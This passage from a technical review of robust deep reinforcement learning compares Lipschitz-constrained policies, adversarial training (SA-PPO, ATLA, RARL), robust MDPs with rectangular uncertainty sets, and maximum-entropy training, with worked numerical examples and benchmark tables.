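$$g(x) = \sqrt{2}\,A^\top \Psi\, \sigma(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1} B x + b).$$

In the Sandwich layer, the rows of the combined matrix $[A\ B]$ are orthonormal, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Because $\Psi^{-1}$ scales the signals before the activation and $\Psi$ scales them back afterwards, an individual matrix can have a spectral norm above 1 even though the layer as a whole never increases the distance between two inputs.

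### What the built-in limit achieved

Barbara and colleagues trained all their policies with PPO. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The unconstrained policy learned sharp boundaries where the torque changes sign, which are optimal when the measurements are perfect. A Sandwich policy with $L = 4$ learned smoother boundaries and did almost as well, with a final test reward of −157 compared with −153 for the unconstrained policy. When the researchers delayed the measurements by a tenth of a second, or added a small error designed to do the most harm, the Sandwich policy could still hold the pendulum up but the unconstrained policy could not. A Sandwich policy with $L = 3$ performed worse, probably because no policy that smooth can do the task well.

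The other task was Pong from pixels. For each network, the researchers measured the nominal score and the smallest disturbance that made the policy lose on average. The disturbances were random noise and errors limited in either $\ell_2$ size or $\ell_\infty$ size (the largest change to any single pixel). In the last three columns, higher numbers mean a more robust policy.

| Network | Bound $L$ | Largest sensitivity found | Nominal score | Random noise | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
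|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.85 | 23.6 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 | 2.08 |
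| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

Spectral normalisation with a sensitivity bound of 10 produced a policy that lost almost every point. Its measured sensitivity was only 2.78, little more than a quarter of what the bound allowed. The Sandwich policy with the same bound played nearly as well as the unconstrained policy, and beating it took an $\ell_2$ attack more than ten times as large as the one needed to beat the unconstrained policy.

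The gain was smaller against disturbances that the $\ell_2$ bound does not directly limit. Compared with the unconstrained policy, the Sandwich policy tolerated $\ell_\infty$ attacks about five times as large, but less than twice as much random noise. The Cayley policy with a bound of 100 had a lower measured sensitivity than the unconstrained network (47 against 738), but slightly less random noise was enough to make it lose. Random errors rarely point in the most harmful direction, so worst-case sensitivity poorly predicts their effect.

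Tightness alone does not explain the ranking either. The Cayley policy's sensitivity came closer to the limit at $L = 10$, but the Sandwich policy was better in every other column. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the Sandwich layer's ability to represent a wider range of functions.

Each row is an average over four trained networks and 20 games. At each step, the attackers looked for the disturbance that most changes the network's output, because they could not compute how a disturbance affects the final score in Pong. A stronger attack might succeed with a smaller disturbance.

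Later work has extended the idea mostly to neighbouring problems. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) constrains policies learned by imitation and derives a limit on how much return they can lose to observation errors. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as a future extension of its training method. Barbara and colleagues left open whether bounded layers can replace training against attacks or work well alongside it.

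### Putting the limit into the objective

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) keeps ordinary networks and changes the training objective. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the maze experiments. The paper starts from a modified MDP, the state-adversarial MDP, in which an adversary picks an observation $\nu(s)$ for each state $s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The policy acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$. Similarly, a faulty GPS reading changes where a car seems to be but not where it is.

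In an ordinary MDP, some policy is best from every state, and a deterministic one suffices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that neither is true in general once an adversary controls the observations. In one example there are three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a reward in state 1, action 1 earns it in states 2 and 3, and the adversary may show the agent any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that is optimal without an adversary has a value of 100, but this falls to 0 with one, since the adversary can always make it choose the wrong action. A policy that flips a coin has a value of 50 in both cases. A policy that always takes action 1 has a value of 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1.

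They could still limit the damage. If $V$ is the expected return without an adversary and $\tilde V$ the expected return under the worst one, then for every state

$$V(s) - \tilde V(s) \le \alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a policy can only brake or drive on, and it brakes with probability 0.9 on one observation and 0.7 on a nearby one, the distance is 0.2.

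The formula gives a very weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities shift by no more than about 1%. The formula is useful in practice because it shows what to penalise, which is a large change in the action distribution between a state and its neighbours.

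For PPO, whose robot policies draw each motor command from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Suppose a robot has one motor and the policy's action has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the worst nearby observation moves the mean action by 0.2, the state contributes $\frac{1}{2}(0.2^2/0.5^2) = 0.08$ to the penalty $\mathcal{R}$. SA-PPO minimises the usual PPO loss plus $\kappa\mathcal{R}$, where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

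Zhang, Chen and colleagues either searched for the worst nearby observation by gradient ascent with added noise, or used a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on how far the policy's output can move within $B(s)$. The noise is needed because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true state. The relaxation is more conservative, but it also yields certificates.

For DQN, the equivalent penalty applies to a state when some observation in $B(s)$ cuts the best action's lead below a small margin. It acts on the same gap $g$ that determines the certified radius. Tests on four Atari games let an attacker change each pixel by one brightness step out of 255. In Pong, ordinary DQN scored 21 without the attack and −21 with it. The version with a convex relaxation (SA-DQN) scored 21 in both cases, and every action it took was provably unaffected by such changes.

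In Road Runner, the same method certified only 47.5% of the actions, yet the score did not fall under attack (44,638 without an attack, 44,732 with one), so a missing certificate does not mean an attack exists. In Freeway, the penalty lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30, while ordinary DQN scored 0 under attack.

The same study also tried a simpler method, training PPO on attacked observations for half or all of its steps, but training failed on all three simulated robots. On the one-legged Hopper, the return without attacks fell from 3,168 to 174 when observations were attacked in half the training steps.

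### Training against an adversary that also learns

A penalty on sharp reactions cannot fix a policy whose plan is fragile. The same group showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) with an agent in a small grid. Its policy is a table, not a neural network, so there is no irregular function to smooth. An adversary that reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one can still repeatedly send the agent into a trap. A policy that remembers earlier observations almost eliminates the adversary's effect, even with only eight internal states.

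The paper's method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), uses the fact that an adversary attacking a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is to choose the observation the agent receives, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary without access to the agent's weights. Such an attack made an ordinary PPO policy on the simulated HalfCheetah run backwards and earn −660, compared with 489 under the strongest earlier attack.

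ATLA alternates between the two learners:

1. Set up one network for the agent and one for the adversary.
2. Freeze the adversary. At each step it sees the true state $s$ and proposes a change $\Delta$. The program clips $s + \Delta$ so that it stays in $B(s)$, and the agent acts on the result.
3. Update the agent with PPO to raise its return, using the observations that it actually received.
4. Freeze the agent, run both again, and update the adversary with PPO on the negative of the agent's rewards.
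5. Repeat from step 2.

Once the adversary is fixed, the agent no longer sees the true state, and memory helps for the same reason as in the grid. The researchers therefore also gave some agents a recurrent network (an LSTM), which carries information from earlier steps. Each cell in the table below gives the nominal return, then the return under the strongest of hundreds of adversaries. For each cell, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

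| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and the SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 5,766 → 2,485 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

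The combination did best under attack on all four robots, although its lead over ATLA without the penalty was negligible on Walker2d. Memory did not help without adversarial training, and PPO with an LSTM fell to −513 on Ant. A stronger penalty could not replace the adversary either. On Hopper, no value of $\kappa$ matched ATLA under attack, and the largest reduced the nominal return to 1,436. But on Ant, where the state has 111 dimensions, SA-PPO was much better than ATLA without the penalty. A smoother network and a better plan therefore both seem to matter, and their relative importance varies with the robot.

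On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack reduced SA-PPO's return by only 17%, but SA-PPO's return without an attack was half of PPO's. That would be a bad tradeoff for a robot with reliable sensors.

### From one decision to a whole episode

A certificate for each decision does not directly guarantee the return, because one changed action can lead to states where later decisions have smaller gaps. In 2020, Zhang, Chen and colleagues thought it was impossible to certify the return for most tasks. Researchers have since done so by adding random noise to the observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews several of these methods and extends the guarantees to a risk-sensitive measure of return.

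*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) contains a version that uses the same Lipschitz argument as above. Suppose the return $F$ always lies between $A$ and $B$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected return then cannot fall below a chosen minimum $\xi$ as long as the adversary's changes over the whole episode, taken together, stay within

$$\frac{\sigma\,(\mathbb{E}[F] - \xi)}{(B - A)\sqrt{2/\pi}}.$$

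For returns between 0 and 100, an expected return of 80, a minimum of 50 and $\sigma = 0.5$, the budget for the episode comes to about 0.19. CAMP then splits this budget into a radius for each step, which training can enlarge. Raising $\sigma$ widens the guarantee only if the policy still earns a good return from noisier observations.

### Fewer connections

Removing weights from a network (pruning) also seems to make it less sensitive. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, combined the state-adversarial MDP with a Lipschitz bound. For common types of policy, the worst-case loss of return is at most $\alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \varepsilon$, where $c$ is a constant and $\tilde L$ is the product of a size measure for each weight matrix. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase these sizes, so pruning cannot loosen the bound.

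The proof does not fully support the paper's title, because deleting a weight can lower the bound $\tilde L$ while making the policy more sensitive. For example, a network might have one input $x$ and two hidden units that both copy $x$ when it is positive. If the output is 5 times one unit minus 4 times the other, it equals $x$ for positive inputs, and its sensitivity is 1. Deleting the weight of −4 raises the sensitivity to 5, while $\tilde L$ falls from about 9.1 to 7.1. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and that training after pruning can make the weights grow again. In their experiments on three simulated robots, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while the policies kept at least 95% of their nominal return.

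In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) used sparse networks to address a different problem, extra inputs that are irrelevant to the task. They added random numbers to a simulated robot's measurements until up to 99% of the inputs were noise. At 99%, the HalfCheetah robot received 1,700 inputs, of which 17 mattered.

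A general Lipschitz bound would help little here. The noise in the other 1,683 inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, typically has a length of about 41, so even a bound of $L = 10$ would let the output change by up to about 410. The network has to be insensitive to those inputs while still responding to the other 17.

Automatic Noise Filtering starts with only 20% of the possible connections in the input layer. Every 1,000 steps it deletes the weakest 5% of those connections and adds the same number at random places. Connections to useful inputs tend to strengthen and remain, while those to noise stay weak and are deleted.

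When 90% of the inputs were noise, SAC could not learn to control the simulated Humanoid within a million steps, while the sparse version reached roughly the return that SAC achieved without noise. On three simpler robots, the sparse version maintained its performance until 98% of the inputs were noise. It also recovered better than the dense networks when the researchers shuffled all the inputs halfway through and let training continue. However, the noise was present throughout training, so these are not zero-shot tests, and the study did not examine errors in the 17 useful measurements.

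### Where the sensitivity goes

Robust training may move a policy's weak points instead of removing them. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary value networks with networks trained with the state-adversarial penalty on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner.

The analysis begins with a measure of how unlikely the original choice of action becomes when the observation changes from $s$ to $s'$:

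$$J(s, s') = -\log \pi\big(s', a^*(s)\big).$$

The gradient of $J$ at $s' = s$ points in the direction of input change that moves the policy away from its choice fastest. Korkmaz collected these gradients over ten episodes and computed the single direction that best summarises them. This direction has one entry per screen pixel, so one can display it as an image.

The robustly trained policies still had such directions, concentrated in small, separate patches of the screen and in different places from those of the ordinary policies. In Road Runner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also changed much more from one state to the next.

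This result is compatible with the certificates. A gradient can spike without changing the action if the best action is far enough ahead of the others, and the certified radius depends on both the gradient and that margin. Korkmaz's plots also standardise the gradients, so they show how unevenly sensitivity is spread over time but not whether it is larger overall. They do suggest that averaging over states can hide moments when a robustly trained policy is easily disrupted by errors larger than those it trained for.

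Korkmaz also cites her earlier results, in which slight rotation, blurring and changes of brightness or perspective did more damage than optimised attacks, and certified training made policies more vulnerable to such changes. In the 2024 analysis, these changes also altered which input directions the policy was sensitive to. In Freeway, the main direction from one ordinary run captured 99% as much of another run's sensitivity as that run's own main direction did, but the figure was 14% after a rotation. Part of this drop is expected, because rotating the picture also moves the pixels that matter.

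### Shifts that a sensitivity bound cannot cover

A Lipschitz bound allows the policy's reaction to grow in proportion to the size of the input change, and many ordinary changes are large. If ten pixels each change by half of the full brightness range, the distance between the old and new screens is about 1.6, or 16 times the radius of 0.1 in the example above. Recolouring a boxer or moving the camera changes far more than ten pixels.

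Bounding a policy's sensitivity also does not stop it from relying on shortcuts. Barbara and colleagues found that the $\ell_2$ attacks that beat their Sandwich policy in Pong obscured the ball and made the opponent's paddle appear in the wrong place. The smooth policy apparently still used the opponent's paddle, the same cue that had misled the agents of Delfosse and colleagues. The bound made it harder to fool the policy with a fake paddle position, but it gives no protection if the paddle disappears from the screen.

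The bound also doesn't cover changes in the dynamics, but for a different reason. On a slippery floor, a robot can fall even if its observations are accurate and its policy responds to them exactly as in training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish their problem from the robust MDP, in which the adversary changes the transition probabilities. The pendulum's tolerance of delayed measurements is a partial exception, because a slightly old measurement of a slowly moving pendulum resembles a small observation error.

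A sensitivity bound also does not show whether a policy is pursuing the right goal. A policy that ignores its observations has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and loses no reward when an adversary perturbs them, even if it earns very little.

Finally, the state-adversarial MDP assumes that the true state is unchanged, so the right action stays the same. If an object has actually moved, the best action may be different, and a policy can be wrong because it barely reacts. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied such changes in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. Before the game began, they placed a few onions or dishes on empty counters, or onions in an empty pot. These changes sharply reduced the rewards of standard agents, and they found that existing robust training methods, designed for small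 observation errors, were poorly suited to them.

Training directly on the altered kitchens can also fail, because an agent that never completes a soup gets no reward to learn from. Wang and Liu therefore first train the agent by imitation to act in the altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original, then continue with reinforcement learning on a mixture of both. They report that this greatly improved rewards in the altered kitchens and sometimes in the original as well.

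## Objectives that train for the worst case, and the effect of entropy bonuses

A worst-case objective can prepare a policy for changes in the dynamics, such as a slippery floor, which limiting the policy's sensitivity does not do. Training maximises the return in whichever of a range of possible environments is worst for the policy, rather than the average return in the training environment.

### The robust MDP

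An ordinary MDP has one transition model $P$. A robust MDP has a whole set of them, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, and the best policy is the one with the highest return under the worst model in the set:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\,[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots].$$

An imagined adversary sees the policy and then picks the model under which it performs worst. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces this formulation to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005).

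Suppose a risky action reaches a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise earns nothing, while a safe action is always worth 8. The risky action has the higher expected value, 9 against 8. But if the probability of success could be as low as 0.7, the risky action is worth only 7 in the worst case, so the robust policy chooses the safe action. On average, that choice earns 1 point less per decision than the risky action if the probability is 0.9, and 1 point more if it is 0.7. Domain randomisation, which averages over possible models, would rate the two actions equally if it drew the probability uniformly between 0.7 and 0.9.

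The robust policy switches to the safe action when the lowest success probability in the set falls below 0.8, so its choice depends heavily on how the designer defines the set. The designer can base the set on the amount of data. If the robot has tried the risky action 10 times and succeeded 9 times, a margin of two standard errors puts the lowest probability at about 0.71, and the robust policy chooses the safe action. After 90 successes in 100 attempts, the same margin puts the lowest probability at 0.84, and the policy chooses the risky action.

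When a task has many steps, the worst model also depends on what happens later. The robust Bellman equation handles this by defining the value of each state through the values of its successors:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. Robust value iteration solves the equation in repeated sweeps, starting with a guess for every state's value. For each state and action, it finds the allowed distribution with the lowest expected next value, usually by shifting as much probability as possible from good next states to bad ones. It then adds the reward and keeps the total for the best action as the state's new value. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls below 1% of its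 initial size after 44 sweeps.

### Picking the worst case one state at a time

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the adversary may combine any allowed distribution for one state-action pair with any allowed distribution for another. An uncertainty set with this property is called $(s,a)$-rectangular, or simply rectangular. Under the weaker condition of $s$-rectangularity, the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other, but its choices for different states cannot.

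Without some such structure, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof based on a network of states in which only the starting state gives a reward. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the agent away from that state for as long as possible. The best it could do is a tour that visits every other state exactly once before returning, so computing the worst-case return would also reveal whether such a tour exists, which is a known NP-hard problem. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) showed that rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which a Bellman-style equation works.

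But uncertainties in the real world are often linked. Suppose a delivery robot must cross one stretch heading east and another heading west, and the wind blows from one direction all day. The robot crosses a stretch with probability 0.7 against the wind and with certainty otherwise. Whichever way the wind blows, it completes the delivery with probability 0.7, so a parcel worth 10 has an expected value of 7. A rectangular adversary may turn the wind between the two stretches, which lowers the probability to 0.49 and the value to 4.9. If refusing the job is worth 6, the rectangular objective makes the robot refuse a delivery that it should accept in any possible wind. The excess caution also grows with route length. On a route with ten alternating stretches, the true worst case is a success rate of 17%, and the rectangular one is 3%.

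Rectangularity can also hide the benefit of learning during an episode. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives 0. The agent does not know which action leads to which state, but this never changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0. A policy that chooses by coin flip each time has 2.37, and one that chooses its first action by coin flip, sees the result and then sticks with the better action has 4.29. Under an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, the adversary could make both actions bad at once, so all three policies would have a worst-case return of 0 and the objective would not distinguish between them.

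Some researchers therefore work with non-rectangular sets. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes one in which the adversary has a single budget for the whole model, so a large change in one place leaves less for the others. These sets make computation harder because the operators that make the sweeps above converge do not exist for them, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

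A worst-case objective also does not rank goals by priority. The warehouse robot's reward still lets it accept more collisions in exchange for more parcels, so if every warehouse in the uncertainty set is busy enough for the short cut along the footpath to increase the total reward, the robust policy takes it.

### A learned opponent in place of the exact worst case

Robust value iteration needs a table with an entry for every state, which is impossible for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaces the exact minimum with a second neural network that learns to make the policy fail. The method, RARL, treats errors in a simulator as missing forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like an extra force on the feet against the direction of motion.

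At each step, the policy and the adversary both see the state. The policy chooses its motor commands, and the adversary chooses forces to apply to selected parts of the body, such as Hopper's foot. Their rewards are opposed, and training alternates between the two networks, as in the later ATLA. The limit on the adversary's force serves as the uncertainty set. A limit of zero gives ordinary training, but if the limit is too high, the adversary always wins and the policy learns nothing.

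Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, on each of five simulated tasks. They then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The RARL policies did better, as expected, since they had practised against similar opponents. The zero-shot tests are more informative because they changed conditions that the adversary could not directly control. When the researchers changed the mass of the robot's torso or the friction of the floor, RARL policies kept more of their return than TRPO policies. When they changed both at once, RARL policies did better for most combinations on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

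RARL also improved some scores without any disturbance. Its best policy earned 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,418 for TRPO, and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,093. The methods were about equal on the other three tasks. The worst-case objective cannot explain these gains, because TRPO directly maximises the undisturbed score and would have found policies at least this good if its training had worked perfectly. Disturbances probably helped the search for a good policy, for instance by knocking the robot out of poor gaits. Some of RARL's advantage under changed mass and friction may therefore come from better training in general rather than from preparation for the worst case.

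The game's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that finding one can be prohibitively difficult with deep networks. In a driving simulation, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that variants of RARL were unsafe and inefficient, probably because the adversary became too strong for the policy to recover. A version that gave the adversary an additional, partly cooperative reward and averaged over past strategies was safer and more robust than ordinary training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly argues that a strict zero-sum game can produce overly cautious policies and unstable training.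 Its method accounts for the adversary's response when updating the policy, and keeps the training environments difficult but solvable.

Newer methods still start from RARL's game, including *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). The *RobustRLlib* benchmark includes RARL and also RFQI, which trains a neural network on a fixed dataset using a worst-case version of the Bellman update. Across the benchmark, robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both got markedly worse as the shifts grew.

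### Penalties that stand in for an adversary

Sometimes a designer can calculate the damage an adversary would do and subtract it from the objective instead of training an adversary. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved when this is possible. Regularisation here means subtracting a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities.

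Uncertain rewards are the simplest case. Suppose an adversary may change the rewards of the actions in a state by amounts $\delta(a)$ whose Euclidean length is at most $\alpha$. Against a policy with action probabilities $\pi(a)$, the worst it can do is

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha} \sum_a \pi(a)\,[\,r(a) + \delta(a)\,] = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \alpha \|\pi\|.$$

If two actions earn 10 and 9 and $\alpha = 3$, a policy that always takes the better one is guaranteed $10 - 3 = 7$. A policy that takes each action half the time is guaranteed $9.5 - 3 \times 0.71$, or about 7.4, because the adversary has to spread its budget over both actions. The penalty therefore favours policies that mix their actions. Training with the penalty gives the same result as training against the adversary.

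For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues derived a second penalty,

$$\alpha_P\, \gamma\, \|V\|\, \|\pi\|,$$

where $\alpha_P$ is the largest change allowed in the state's table of transition probabilities and $\|V\|$ is the length of the list of all state values. The penalty grows with the values because a wrong turn costs more when there is more to lose. Since it depends on both the policy and the values, they call the result a twice regularised MDP.

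In a test on a 5 by 5 grid, evaluating one policy took 0.008 seconds with ordinary updates, 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a solver that computed the worst case at every update. The penalty and the solver gave the same values, as the theorem predicts. The experiment did not measure how policies perform when the grid changes.

The proof that the updates converge holds only for small uncertainty. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 25 states, $\alpha_P$ can be at most about 0.002, whereas lowering a success probability from 0.9 to 0.7, as in the risky action above, is a change of 0.28. The proof also caps $\alpha_P$ with a second expression, whose meaning Derman and colleagues describe as unclear. It works out to the smallest transition probability out of the state, so the cap is 0 in any grid where the agent cannot reach every cell in one step. The updates still converged in the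 experiment, so these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The adversary is also stronger than any real environment could be, because the transition probabilities need not sum to 1 after its changes. If every state had the same value, changing the next state could not lower the agent's expected return, but the penalty would still be positive. This may add to the excess caution that rectangularity causes.

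Derman and colleagues proved the equivalence for tabular problems and left neural networks for later work. Their policy gradient formula covers only uncertain rewards. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test the twice regularised update directly on deep networks. The closest is probably *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which tests penalties on several continuous control tasks. But its penalties protect against altered observations, and it derives upper bounds on the loss of return instead of an exact equivalence. Its method adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, so the designer does not have to choose it.

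### Entropy bonuses

Many common algorithms, SAC among them, already reward randomness. Maximum-entropy training adds a bonus to the reward at each step for the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

$$\sum_t \big( r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)] \big), \qquad \mathcal{H}[\pi] = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a).$$

A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0, and a coin flip has an entropy of about 0.69. The coefficient $\alpha$, also called the temperature, sets how strongly the objective rewards randomness. The entropy bonus was known mainly as an aid to exploration, but researchers had long suspected that it also makes policies more robust.

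In the example of the risky and safe actions, the best policy under the entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$ still takes the risky action about 73% of the time.

| Objective | Takes the risky action | Expected value if success probability is 0.9 | Expected value if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | always | 9 | 7 |
| Worst case over 0.7 to 0.9 | never | 8 | 8 |
| Entropy bonus, $\alpha = 1$ | 73% | 8.73 | 7.27 |

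The bonus makes the policy mix the two actions, so it loses less when the odds get worse. But the mixture depends only on the expected values, 9 and 8, so it would be the same if the safe action were the uncertain one.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, worked out which worst-case problems the bonus solves. For uncertain rewards, they proved that maximum-entropy training is equivalent to training against an adversary that may choose any reward function from a certain set. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this kind of result to a broad class of penalties and gives a formula for the set. For one choice between two actions with $\alpha = 1$, and with the limit drawn so that the unchanged rewards only just qualify, the formula becomes

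$$e^{-\delta_1} + e^{-\delta_2} \le 2.$$

To lower one action's reward by 0.4, this adversary has to raise the other's by at least 0.68. Loosening the limit lets it lower both, which reduces the guaranteed return but doesn't change the best policy. The designer can scale the set of allowed reward changes by adjusting $\alpha$, but cannot reshape it to cover the particular rewards that are uncertain.

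An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), shows that maximum-entropy training can solve any problem with uncertain rewards if it is given a suitable reward function. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine proved a weaker result. Maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return, and the policy has to train on a modified, pessimistic reward instead of the reward the designer cares about:

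$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T} \log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s, a],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The logarithm makes the policy cautious, since going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10. The other term rewards actions with unpredictable outcomes, where an adversary has less to exploit. The size of the set of dynamics covered by the guarantee grows with the policy's entropy, so a larger $\alpha$ buys more protection.

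Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge several limits to their guarantee. It does not apply to the reward the policy trains on. The pessimistic reward requires knowing how random the environment is in each state, unless it is equally random everywhere. Rewards must be positive, which rules out the risky action above because it sometimes earns nothing. The guarantee also covers a different set of dynamics from the ones researchers usually study, so a maximum-entropy policy may not be robust to those. Derman and colleagues add that the analysis treats uncertainty about rewards and transitions separately, which leaves open what happens when an adversary can change both.

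In experiments, maximum-entropy training made policies more robust than standard training did. In one task, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did.

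Comparisons between SAC and TD3 do not isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. A cleaner test varied only $\alpha$, the weight on the bonus, and moved the puck partway through the episode. All the policies did well when the puck was not moved, but only the one with the largest $\alpha$ coped with larger disturbances. On simulated robots with altered masses, maximum-entropy training with a large $\alpha$ did at least as well as two methods that train against an adversary, and it is much simpler.

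### Where the bonus helps on deep networks

Deep-network tests from 2025 support part of this picture and suggest a different explanation for it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained agents without noise at various temperatures, on a simulated pendulum and on Hopper, and then added random noise to their actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures more reliably avoided failures such as falling, but they earned lower returns.

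In these tests the agents always took their single most likely action, so they could not have benefited from using multiple routes at test time. Instead, the bonus changes which states a policy prefers. On a narrow ledge only one action may be safe, so the policy cannot earn an entropy bonus there without risking a fall. Suppose crossing the ledge takes four steps, a wider path takes six, and the policy loses 1 point per step. If three actions are equally good at every step of the wider path, the bonus there is about $1.1\alpha$ per step. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy loses a net 2.7 points on the wider path and 4 on the ledge, so it takes the wider path. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it takes the ledge. A policy that avoids ledges has room for error even when it acts without randomness.

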